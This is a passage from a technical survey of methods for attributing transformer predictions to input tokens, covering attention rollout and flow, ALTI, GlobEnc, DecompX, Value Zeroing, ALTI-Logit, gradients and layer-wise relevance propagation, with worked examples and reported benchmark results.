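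Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a broader comparison on five text-classification datasets. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. On Yelp reviews, for instance, the probability fell by 0.260 for rollout and 0.383 for raw attention. Their version of plain attention flow beat raw attention on four datasets, but usually only slightly. So the large gain in the verb experiment doesn't seem to carry over to other encoders, at least for rollout.

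### How much a position keeps

The correction assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. In the worked example, rollout without the correction would give token 1 a share of 0.4 and token 2 a share of 0.6, which reverses the ranking. If attention supplied only a fifth of each new vector, token 1 would get 0.768.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much other positions contribute to the output of each attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalisation. They split this output into a part from the position's own input vector and a part from other positions, and compared the lengths of the two parts. On Wikipedia text, other positions supplied an average of 18.8% in the standard BERT model and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar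 model, whereas the equal-weight correction implies 48.6% and 47.9%. The measured shares are lower because the vectors that pass through the residual connection are much larger than those that attention adds, and layer normalisation reduces attention's part a little further.

No other fixed number would work, because the proportion in BERT ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers, and averaged 37% in a tiny version of BERT and 15% in a large one. The error compounds with depth. A position that keeps half of its content at each of 12 layers retains about 0.02% by that direct route, whereas one that keeps 80% retains about 7%.

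Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the same assumption on ten decoder-only language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They estimated how much each position in a text influences the next token, averaged over many texts, and compared this profile with one based on gradients. They measured the gap between the two profiles as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn one into the other. The gap averaged 0.60 with the fixed weight of one half, hardly better than the 0.62 they got by ignoring residual connections. It fell to 0.09 when they gave each layer its own weight, measured from the sizes of the vectors. The results were nearly the same when they blanked tokens instead of taking gradients.

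All three versions shared the same attention matrices, so the residual weight must account for the difference. However, the test concerns average influence by position and doesn't show whether a method picks out the right word in a particular sentence. The fixed weight also did better for some models on longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, one 7-billion-parameter model had a distance of 0.15 with the fixed weight and 0.14 with the measured ones.

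### Vectors, signs and outputs

The equation behind the correction leaves out the matrix $W_V$, which transforms each vector before attention averages it. A head can give a position a large weight and still take almost nothing from it if the transformed vector is short. Conversely, large embeddings made up for tiny weights in the earlier experiments on deceptive attention. In BERT, 97.1% of attention's output comes from other positions if only the weights are counted, but Kobayashi and colleagues found 85.2% when they also counted the vectors. Later methods therefore replace the raw weights with measures of what each position contributes.

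Rollout and flow also leave out the feed-forward networks, which can't move information between positions but can amplify one part of a vector and suppress another. If 60% of a vector came from "bat" and 40% from "attic", rollout assumes the proportions are the same after the feed-forward network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of explanation methods for images, lists ignoring nonlinear steps as one of rollout's main weaknesses.

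Attention weights are never negative, so neither method can distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, as *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) points out for rollout. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly chose a singular verb, and both methods gave high scores to both nouns. We can't tell from the scores whether the plural "systems" pushed the model towards the wrong answer or helped it work out which noun was the subject.

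The maps also don't depend on which output we want to explain, because the matrix product doesn't involve the logits. *Protego* (2025) notes this limitation for image classifiers. When a translation model is choosing between "sie" and "er", the rollout map for that position is the same for both words, so rollout can't be used for contrastive attribution.

Gradients can supply the link to the output that attention weights alone lack. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative results to zero and use the rest as capacities. In their masking test, this method beat plain flow on all five datasets. On long film reviews, the fall in probability was 0.498, compared with 0.313 for plain flow. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, go further by passing relevance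 backwards through the layers, in place of what they call heuristic propagation along the attention graph.

### Bias towards the first tokens in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so any share of attention that reaches it in the graph stays with it through all the layers below.

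A two-token example shows the effect. Suppose that in every layer the second position divides its attention equally between the two tokens. After the residual correction, its weights are 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the first position. Over 12 layers, the second token's share of its own position falls to 0.75¹², or about 3%, and the first token's share rises to about 97%, even though no layer gave the first token more attention than the second.

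Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version for models without residual connections. If the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds, the share of token *j* after *t* layers is at most

$$C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

for every token after the first, where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, whatever the text says. Herasimchyk and colleagues extended the proof to residual connections. They showed that any fixed attention share, including one half, still leads to the same collapse in a deep enough model. A model can avoid it only if the attention shares become small quickly enough that their sum over all layers stays finite.

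In the gradient profiles that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured in real models, however, the most recent tokens had a lot of influence as well as the earliest ones. An uncorrected rollout of a decoder-only translation model would therefore exaggerate the importance of the start of the input, usually an instruction, a start marker or the beginning of the source.

To correct for position, Metzger and colleagues rescale the flow for each token so that all tokens would score the same if all attention weights were equal. The rescaling removes the effect of the graph's shape but leaves the other assumptions in place. Metzger and colleagues also extend the graph to encoder-decoder models by connecting every decoder layer to the encoder's final layer, with the cross-attention weights as capacities, so flow can run from a word of the translation back to the source.

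### Looking for lost negation

In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used attention flow to investigate whether negations missing from their transformer's translations had failed to reach the decoder. The model handled negation correctly in 93.4% of cases from English to Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese to English, but it sometimes left the negation out. For example, it translated a Chinese phrase meaning "unhappily, Murillo heard of" as "fortunately, Murillo knew that".

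They started with raw cross-attention. When they forced the model to produce the reference translation, the source's negation words received much more attention than when the model dropped them. However, this comparison can't detect errors in practice because it requires a reference translation. In the model's own output, attention on correctly translated negation words ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, which covered most of the values for dropped ones. The correlation between attention and correct translation never exceeded 0.23.

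Attention flow did no better. Tang and colleagues calculated the flow from several decoder layers to each negation word in the source, took the maximum for each word and averaged the results. From English to Chinese, the averages for the last decoder layer were 0.77 for translated negation words and 0.78 for dropped ones. From Chinese to English, the averages were 0.82 and 0.72, but the correlation with correct translation was only 0.07. Across all layers and both directions, the averages lay between 0.70 and 0.91, and no correlation was above 0.15.

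Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the information about negation did reach the decoder, and that monitoring or adjusting attention flow is unlikely to prevent the error. The practical advice seems sound, since flow did not distinguish the two groups. The claim about information is harder to accept, because flow measures how much the attention weights would allow through, regardless of what the vectors contain, and taking the maximum raises the scores further. They report flow only for negation words, so it is unclear whether 0.8 is high for a source word. The negation may have reached the decoder, but the scores would probably be similar if an earlier layer had erased it.

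They suspect the training data is partly to blame. By a rough automatic count, 17.4% of the Chinese–English sentence pairs had a negation word on only one side, which could weaken the link between negation in the two languages. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the count had misclassified 30.

### Rollout on images

Rollout remains popular for vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them as tokens. These models are usually encoders, so they avoid the decoder's bias towards the first token. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied rollout to a small vision transformer that classifies defects on silicon wafers. They removed pixels from the highest score to the lowest and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the whole process. A good ranking makes the probability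 fall early, so a lower average is better.

When Jia and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with zeros, rollout scored 0.211, where lower is better. Three other networks, paired with the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout lost its lead, scoring 0.693 while the other three scored between 0.559 and 0.700. They suggest that blurring leaves part of a compact defect visible, which would penalise a method that had located it precisely. These comparisons involve different networks as well as different explanation methods. On the same vision transformer, a method that masks random parts of the image 4,000 times scored 0.093 with zeros, against 0.221 for rollout in that run, although rollout needs only one pass through the model.

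They repeated the test on photographs of manufactured objects, where human annotators had outlined the defects. Rollout's map overlapped the outlines more than any Grad-CAM map did, but it had the worst score when they removed the pixels it ranked highest.

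## Measuring what each token contributes inside a layer

A very short vector adds almost nothing to a head's output, even if its attention weight is large. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Later methods extended the idea to the rest of the layer and eventually to the logit of a particular output token.

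### Weights and vector lengths

Write a head's output at position *i* as

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f$ applies the value matrix and then the matrix that maps the head's output back to full width. The contribution of position *j* is the length $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Suppose a head at the word "it" draws on three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution |
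|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "bat" | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| "attic" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The separator gets 80% of the attention but contributes only 9% of the total length, while "bat" contributes 81%. For a layer with several heads, the method adds the heads' vectors for each position before measuring the length, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

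BERT's separators behave much like the one in the table. Across 992 Wikipedia texts, the rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports an earlier guess that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern. Correcting for vector length probably makes only a modest difference for most other tokens, since the standard deviation of the lengths was only about 22% of their mean in an average head.

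Kobayashi and colleagues also repeated the word-alignment test on German–English transformers. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4%. When they aligned the source with the word the decoder had just received, the rate fell from 29.8% to 25.0%, which was lower than one statistical aligner's (28.4%) but not GIZA++'s. Finding the best layer normally requires the correct alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest contributions instead happened to pick the best layer in the second setting, but it gave an error rate of 83.0% in the first.

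The measure and all the later methods in this section treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so they can't give a token credit for changing where a head attends. If "harmless" changes the query at "it" so that the head attends to "bat" instead of "attic", "harmless" gets no credit for the shift. The 2020 measure also leaves out the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network.

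### Splitting up the normalisation

In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. The residual connection is easy to include, because it simply adds $x_i$ to the position's own part. Layer normalisation is harder. If the vector *y* is a sum of parts $y_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \;+\; \beta$$

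Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the method can subtract each part's mean separately. Standard deviations don't add this way, so it divides every part by the same *s*(*y*).

The parts then add up exactly to the output, apart from β, which belongs to no token. They don't measure what the output would have been without a given token, because removing the token would also change *s*(*y*).

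This decomposition produced the 18.8% average share for other positions in BERT. At masked words, which the model has to infer from context, the share rose to 19–30% in the middle and upper layers. The decomposition still leaves out the feed-forward network.

### ALTI: distance to the output

Measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector leaves out direction, so a long vector that points away from the output counts as a large contribution. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) corrected this with ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions).

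ALTI starts from the same decomposition. Swapping the order of the sums over heads and positions gives the output of the attention block as

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{bias terms}$$

$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{s_i}\, L\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) + [i=j]\,x_i\Big)$$

where *h* runs over the heads, *L* subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale, and $[i=j]$ is 1 for the position itself and 0 otherwise. The attention weights and the standard deviation $s_i$ keep the values they had in the original run.

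Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons not to use the length of $T_i(x_j)$. These vectors point in many different directions, especially in the lower layers, so direction carries information. A few entries of a transformer's vectors are also extremely large, and the ordinary length squares every entry, so those few dominate it. ALTI instead takes the Manhattan distance between each vector and the output, which adds up the absolute differences between their entries. It subtracts this from the output's own Manhattan length, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

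$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

For a small example, suppose the output at "it" is (6, 1), with a Manhattan length of 7, and that three positions supply it:

| Position | Vector | Share by ordinary length | Distance to output | 7 minus distance | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | (4, 1) | 0.38 | 2 | 5 | 0.83 |
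| "attic" | (0, −3) | 0.28 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| "it" | (2, 3) | 0.34 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |

Measured by vector length, "attic" contributes more than a quarter of the output, even though its vector pushes against the final result. ALTI assigns it a contribution of zero, which isn't quite right either, because the output would have been (6, 4) without "attic". ALTI measures how much each token supports the layer's output vector, and it doesn't show when a token pushes against that vector.

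ALTI scores the input tokens by multiplying the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. It needs no separate correction for the residual connection because each position's own share already includes it.

The main experiment deleted the highest-ranked tokens and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on short film reviews, the fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.317 for ALTI. On long reviews, the falls were 0.090, 0.214 and 0.308, in the same order. ALTI also gave more consistent rankings than gradients across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points.

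Most of the improvement over earlier decompositions comes from comparing each vector with the output. The fall on short reviews was 0.134 when using vector lengths instead of distances, and 0.300 when using Euclidean distance. ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network and the classifier, so its scores are the same for every class.

### GlobEnc: the second normalisation

In BERT, another residual connection and normalisation follow the feed-forward network. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added both to the length-based measure and multiplied the results across layers. It held the attention weights and the standard deviations in both normalisations fixed. It left out the feed-forward network's direct effect because the network isn't linear, although the network's output still influences the second standard deviation.

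They compared the resulting rankings with a ranking based on gradients multiplied by the input embeddings. The table gives the average rank correlations for BERT on film reviews, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on detecting hate speech.

| Measure used in each layer | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
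| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalisation makes the scores useless, even though the model performs this step. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalisation has a few extreme learned scales, and that the extremes in one tend to be opposite to those in the other. They suspect the two normalisations partly cancel. But ALTI works with only the first normalisation, and adding the second made almost no difference to it, so the problem seems to come from combining normalisation with plain lengths.

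### DecompX: keeping the vectors

ALTI and GlobEnc reduce each contribution to a single number before moving to the next layer. Like rollout, they then can't take into account that the next layer might amplify one token's part and suppress another's. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, kept the vectors instead. At every layer, DecompX writes the vector at each position as a sum with one part per input token,

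$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

and sends each part through the layer separately. The attention weights and standard deviations stay at their original values, which makes those steps linear.

DecompX also approximates the feed-forward network's activation function, which is applied to each neuron's total input ζ. It replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point $(\zeta, f_{act}(\zeta))$. DecompX then multiplies each token's part of the input by the line's slope, $\theta = f_{act}(\zeta)/\zeta$, so the parts still add up to the neuron's true output.

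A simple activation function passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If "bat" supplies 5 and "attic" supplies −3, the neuron outputs 2 and the slope is 1, so the tokens get credits of 5 and −3. If "bat" supplies only 2, the total is −1 and both the output and the slope are zero, so neither token gets any credit, even though "attic" lowered the output from 2 to zero.

DecompX also divides each of the model's learned bias vectors among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute dot product of each token's part with the bias. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, but it had little effect on the rankings. Finally, DecompX passes the parts through the classifier, which gives every token a positive or negative score for each class. The scores for a class add up to its logit.

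Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest in four English classification tasks. On film reviews, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.307 with GlobEnc's rankings, 0.416 with ALTI's and 0.627 with DecompX's. When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, BERT's accuracy dropped by 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next-best vector-based method.

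The feed-forward network seems to account for only part of this gain. Adding it to GlobEnc raised the result on film reviews from 0.307 to 0.326. Removing the classifier from DecompX lowered the results more than removing the feed-forward network or the biases, which makes sense because the classifier determines which parts of the final vector matter. Even without the feed-forward network and biases, keeping the vectors worked better than multiplying single numbers across layers. The experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't show how well the method works for text generation.

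### Value Zeroing: changing the layer and running it again

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, replaced the algebra with a small experiment inside each layer. To measure how much position *i* draws on position *j*, Value Zeroing sets the value vector at *j* to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output at *i*. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

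$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\; \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Value Zeroing keeps the queries, keys and attention weights the same. Removing the whole vector at *j* would also change the attention weights, so the score would mix the effect of that change with the effect of removing the value. The method reruns everything after the attention step, so it includes the feed-forward network without an approximation and lets the layer normalization standard deviations change.

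Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection in place, so its scores don't show how much of its old content a position keeps. Mohebbi and colleagues chose this deliberately. They object to the low mixing shares that Kobayashi and colleagues reported, arguing that the vector in the residual connection already contains context from lower layers. That is a good reason not to read the reported 18.8% as the share of context in the whole model, but the figure can still be correct for a single layer. Value Zeroing scores also have no sign and don't refer to a particular output.

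The main experiment used sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose "do" over "does" because "pictures" is plural. It chose correctly 96% of the time. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the deciding words more weight than the methods based on attention or vector lengths did.

This only shows that the scores match what a linguist would expect, so Mohebbi and colleagues also blanked out each token and measured the loss in probability. They multiplied the layer scores of each method across layers and compared the rankings:

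| Method | Correlation with blanking, pretrained BERT | After further training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it is still weak. GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients on classification tasks but has no useful relation to blanking here. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a method's success depends a lot on what we compare it with. In the DecompX paper, Modarressi and colleagues criticise this comparison for relying on multiplication across layers and for its choice of metric.

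*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied Value Zeroing, along with vector lengths, to both encoder-only and encoder-decoder speech models.

### ALTI-Logit: contributions to a particular token

To explain why a language model wrote "sie" rather than "er", we need scores that refer to those two tokens. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, derived them from the residual connections. In a decoder-only model, the final vector at the last position is the starting embedding plus the outputs of every attention block and every feed-forward network. The logit of a token *w* is the dot product of this vector with the token's column $U_w$ in the output matrix. It therefore splits into one term for each of these components, and the term for an attention block splits further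 by position:

$$\Delta^{l}_{w \leftarrow j} = T^{l}_{t,j}\big(x^{l-1}_j\big) \cdot U_w$$

This is the amount position *j* adds to the logit of *w* in layer *l* when the model predicts from position *t*. A negative value means position *j* lowers the logit.

The vector at position *j* is already a mixture of input tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI to divide what the vector adds to the logit among those tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts "time" after a text containing "upon". In one layer, the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit. ALTI estimates that "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so "upon" receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A token's final score is the sum of these amounts over all layers.

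To get a contrastive attribution, we subtract each token's score for "er" from its score for "sie", so a token that raises both logits equally gets a score of zero.

ALTI-Logit can give a token's contribution the wrong sign, because the logit terms are signed but the ALTI shares are not. Suppose a vector adds 10 to the margin of "sie" over "er", and ALTI assigns half of that vector to "attic". ALTI-Logit then assigns +5 to "attic", even if the part of the vector that came from "attic" lowered that margin.

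ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights and standard deviations constant. It measures what each feed-forward network adds to the logit but doesn't trace this back to any token, so it can miss some of a token's influence. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that". The neuron presumably responds to information from the determiner, but the method attributes none of the neuron's contribution to that word. Arras and colleagues, who extended the method to Llama models for their 2025 benchmark, also point out this limitation.

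The main experiment used most of Yin and Neubig's grammar test and added longer sentences. The score is again the average of 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word. These are results for the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters:

| Deciding word | Distance in tokens | ALTI-Logit | Without ALTI's tracing | Gradient size | Deleting tokens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
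| Determiner, for the next noun ("these children") | 1 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Verb, for a fitting agent ("hated by the teachers") | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Subject, for a nearby verb | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Subject, for a distant verb | 16.4 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Name of the person who receives something | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

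Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their scores match the linguistic evidence more consistently than gradients or deletion. That holds for most of these rows, but gradients did much better on the passive sentences. Tracing the mixture of tokens helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction. It worsened the result when that word came directly before the prediction, possibly because it moved some of the credit to other words.

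GPT-2 was more likely to choose the wrong continuation when the deciding words contributed little to the margin between the two. A grammar test can't show that the scores are faithful, but this pattern makes it more likely that they are, because a method that merely highlighted the words a linguist would pick wouldn't produce it.

They also applied the logit terms to translation, measuring how much each encoder vector raised the logit of the word in the reference translation. This avoids one problem with the alignment test, because the logit terms measure the effect on the reference word even when the model would have predicted another. In the best layer of the German–English model, the logit terms had an alignment error rate of 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights and 41.4% for vector lengths. In a larger multilingual model, their error rate was 27.3%, compared with 96.4% for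 attention weights.

However, these scores measure the contributions of the encoder's output vectors, each of which already combines information from several source words. ALTI+, which extends ALTI to encoder-decoder models, traces the contributions back through the encoder to the source words and also measures the contribution of the target prefix.

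## Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods and relevance propagation start from the logit and work backwards to the tokens, whereas contribution methods follow each token's part forwards through the layers. Working backwards usually takes one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, which is also used in training, however many tokens the input has.

### Gradients and saturation

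Write $\ell$ for the logit to explain and $x_i$ for the embedding of token *i*. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}\ell$ has one entry for each entry of the embedding. To turn it into a single score, Arras and colleagues add up the absolute values of the entries, or their squares:

$$R_i = \|\nabla_{x_i}\ell\|_1 \quad\text{or}\quad R_i = \|\nabla_{x_i}\ell\|_2^2$$

These scores are never negative. Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding instead, so it can also show evidence against a prediction:

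$$R_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\ell$$

For a linear function, this scores each input by exactly the amount it contributed to the output. In the earlier example of the two investments, the scores would be 105,000 and 10,000.

Both methods fail when a function levels off. Take

$$f(x) = 4 \cdot \min(1, x)$$

at *x* = 2. The output is 4, and it would be 0 without the input, but the function is flat at 2. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input.

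Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by looking at more than one point. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \int_0^1 f'\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 4 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 4. With several inputs, all of them move along the line together, and their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. In the earlier example of the two bats, each mention gets a score of 2, which is half the margin of 4.

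However, the score depends on the baseline. A baseline of 0.5 gives *x* a score of 2, and a baseline of 1 gives it 0, because the function has already reached 4 there. For text, the baseline is often a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Arras and colleagues warn that this may be a poor choice and that there is no way to find a better one without an answer key. Integrated gradients is also slower, since each point on the line needs its own backward pass.

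### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was originally a method for finding which pixels an image classifier had relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer, to measure the importance of attention heads. LRP treats the logit as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it down layer by layer. Under the conservation principle, every layer must pass on all the relevance it receives:

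$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \ell$$

Each sum runs over all the neurons in a layer, and layer 0 holds the input embeddings. Because the total is fixed, researchers have also used LRP to divide a translation model's predictions between the source and the target prefix.

In a linear layer, neuron *j* computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$. LRP divides its relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each one added:

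$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, with weights of 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron's value is 4. Suppose also that the layers above have given this neuron a relevance of 2. Ignoring the small constant ε, the first input gets 6/4 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −2/4 × 2 = −1. The two scores add up to 2, as conservation requires.

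If the layer also adds a learned bias of 1, the neuron's value is 5. The inputs then get 2.4 and −0.8, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.4.

The constant ε matters when the inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, their sum is only 0.1, and a relevance of 2 turns into scores of 120 and −118. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these to 60 and −59, but they now add up to 1 instead of 2, so half the relevance is lost.

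An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes its relevance on unchanged. This is equivalent to the straight line through the origin that DecompX uses. This rule also handles saturation. In the example above, *x* gets the full 4, as it did from integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.

### Why attention and normalisation break the rules

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) examines gradient times input as a form of LRP. This method conserves relevance in linear layers without biases, but the paper shows that two parts of a transformer break conservation.

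The first is layer normalisation. Added up over a whole vector, gradient times input measures how quickly the logit would change if the vector grew longer without changing direction. Normalisation cancels changes in length, so the answer is almost zero:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_j R(y_j)$$

Here *x* is the input to the normalisation, *y* is its output, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the normalisation passes only about 0.001% of the total relevance back to its input. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel, so they are not shares of the logit.

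The second is attention, which multiplies attention weights by value vectors, both of which depend on the input. For a product *y* = *a*·*v*, gradient times input assigns the full *y* to both *a* and *v*, so the total is twice what it should be. The softmax adds to the error. Under a simplifying assumption, Ali and colleagues found that the error depends on the covariance between the raw attention scores and the vectors that the head averages. The scores are computed from those same vectors, so the covariance is rarely zero, and the explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little.

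These errors can be severe. In a transformer trained to classify handwritten digits, the total of the gradient-times-input scores tended to fall as the output rose.

### Treating both as constants

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Attention and normalisation then become linear layers, and the ordinary LRP rule applies. All the relevance goes through the value vectors and none through the queries and keys, so a word that only changes where a head attends gets no credit, as with ALTI and DecompX.

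To test the method, they replaced every token in a text with a marker for unknown words and restored the tokens in order of relevance. The score is the average probability of the correct class along the way, so a higher score means the method put useful tokens first. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
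| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With constant standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all the improvement over gradient times input comes from the normalisation rule. Treating the attention weights as constant helps very little on short reviews, and on long ones it makes the result slightly worse unless the standard deviation is held constant too.

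They also used LRP to look for gender bias in a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the model most strongly towards a positive classification, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards a negative one.

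### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to the calculation of the attention weights themselves. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally, so half goes to the value vector and half to the attention weight. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax. If $q_i$ is the raw score for position *i* and $a_i$ is the resulting attention weight, the rule is

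$$R_{q_i} = q_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k} \Big)$$

Finally, the query and the key each get half of the raw score's relevance.

Suppose a head at "it" has raw scores of 1.10 for "bat" and 0 for "attic", which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With an attention weight of 1, the value vector at "bat" would add 4 to the margin of "sie" over "er", and the one at "attic" would add nothing. The head therefore adds 0.75 × 4 = 3. Ali and colleagues' rule gives all 3 to the value vector at "bat". AttnLRP gives 1.5 to the value vector and 1.5 to its attention weight. The softmax rule then passes 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 to the query and key.

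The remaining 1.09 doesn't reach any token. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, because a softmax produces equal weights even when every raw score is zero. In the example, equal weights would still have added 2 to the margin, so it makes sense that the raw scores don't receive all the relevance. But as a result, AttnLRP doesn't fully conserve relevance among the tokens.

AttnLRP also scores individual neurons. Using a sentence about where ice bears live, Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron that responds to words about cold and winter. When they switched it off and activated neurons for dry climates or for sweets, the model's answer changed from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

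*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the equal split because it depends on how a product is written. If 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the factors get 6, 6 and 12, but if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24. The paper also compares two attention networks without a softmax that differ only in this grouping, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. In ordinary attention the softmax prevents such regrouping, so the experiment shows a flaw in the rule but not how much it matters in practice.

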